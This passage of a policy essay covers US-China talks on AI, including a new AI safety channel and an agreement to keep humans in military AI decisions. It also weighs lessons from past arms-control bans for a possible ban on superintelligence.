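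Trump also said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant that he would accept rules agreed with Xi but reject rules from an international body. If so, he might prefer a treaty run by the United States and China to one run by the United Nations, but he has not proposed either.

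The United States and China have at least started talking about AI. Officials held their first dialogue on it in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. In November, Bessent said each side would use the channel to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

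Bessent said the presidents agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had similarly agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

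The military agreement restricts how armies use AI but would let both countries build systems as powerful as they like. Sharing test methods could do more for a future ban. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and got the same worrying results, their governments might at least start from similar estimates of the risk. But Bessent also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so the administration seems to expect the race to continue.

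China talks more about cooperation. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In July Xi said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia and India.

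These proposals would spread advanced AI more widely, whereas a ban would restrict it. They also suit a country that is behind and would gain from access to others' technology. China could still support a ban that halted work in the United States, which is ahead, but it would have to accept limits on publishing the models it now wants to share.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with civilian AI, and neither can bind governments. The panel could help narrow the disagreement about risk if American and Chinese officials trusted its findings. The United States seems unlikely to accept stronger UN rules while Trump is in office.

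### Which bans have held

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth studied past attempts at arms control and found that success depends on whether states want a ban and can make it work. States are more willing to give up a weapon if they see it as horrible or destabilising and of little military value. A ban is easier to keep if it is clear what is banned, if members can check compliance, and if only a few countries need to agree.

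The cases in the table broadly fit these factors, although judging each factor after the event makes a good fit easier to find.

| Ban | Value of what it forbids | How clear the line is | Outside checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Fairly clear | None | Has largely held |
| Human cloning | Almost none | Very clear | Few | No credible report of a cloned person |
| Chemical weapons | Limited against well-equipped armies | Depends on purpose | Inspectors | Most states comply, but Syria did not |
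| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Depends on purpose | None | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
| Nuclear weapons, for most states | Very high | Fairly clear | Inspectors | Nine nuclear-armed states |

Whether a ban holds seems to depend more on how much states want what it forbids than on inspections. The bans on blinding lasers and human cloning have held with hardly any outside checks because almost nobody wanted either. But in the 1930s the naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety, and Germany and the United States abandoned that rule in the Second World War, when it limited an effective weapon.

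Nuclear weapons are the main exception, since most states have gone without them despite their enormous value. American protection was part of the reason, and an AI treaty might need similar guarantees for countries that gave up their chips. But unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a ban on superintelligence would require the strongest powers to give up the most.

Matthijs Maas drew three lessons from nuclear history in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon, and organised groups of experts can push governments towards agreements. But many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents that nobody can fully prevent, so he considers promises of meaningful human control largely inadequate. The biologists' warning against mirror bacteria supports his point about experts. Prominent AI experts, however,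 disagree with one another, and many work for the companies a ban would restrict. His point about accidents suggests the Shenzhen agreement would offer limited protection even if both armies kept it.

By Scharre and Lamberth's factors, a superintelligence ban has one clear advantage, since few countries could build such a system at present. But it is unclear exactly what the ban would cover, and compliance could be only partly checked. The value of superintelligence to a state depends on whether anyone could control it, which is disputed. If Lord Browne is right that nobody could, it has no more military use than a cloned soldier, and governments that believed him could give it up with little loss. Trump says the winner of the race will probably "win, period", which would make superintelligence more valuable than any weapon states have agreed to forgo.
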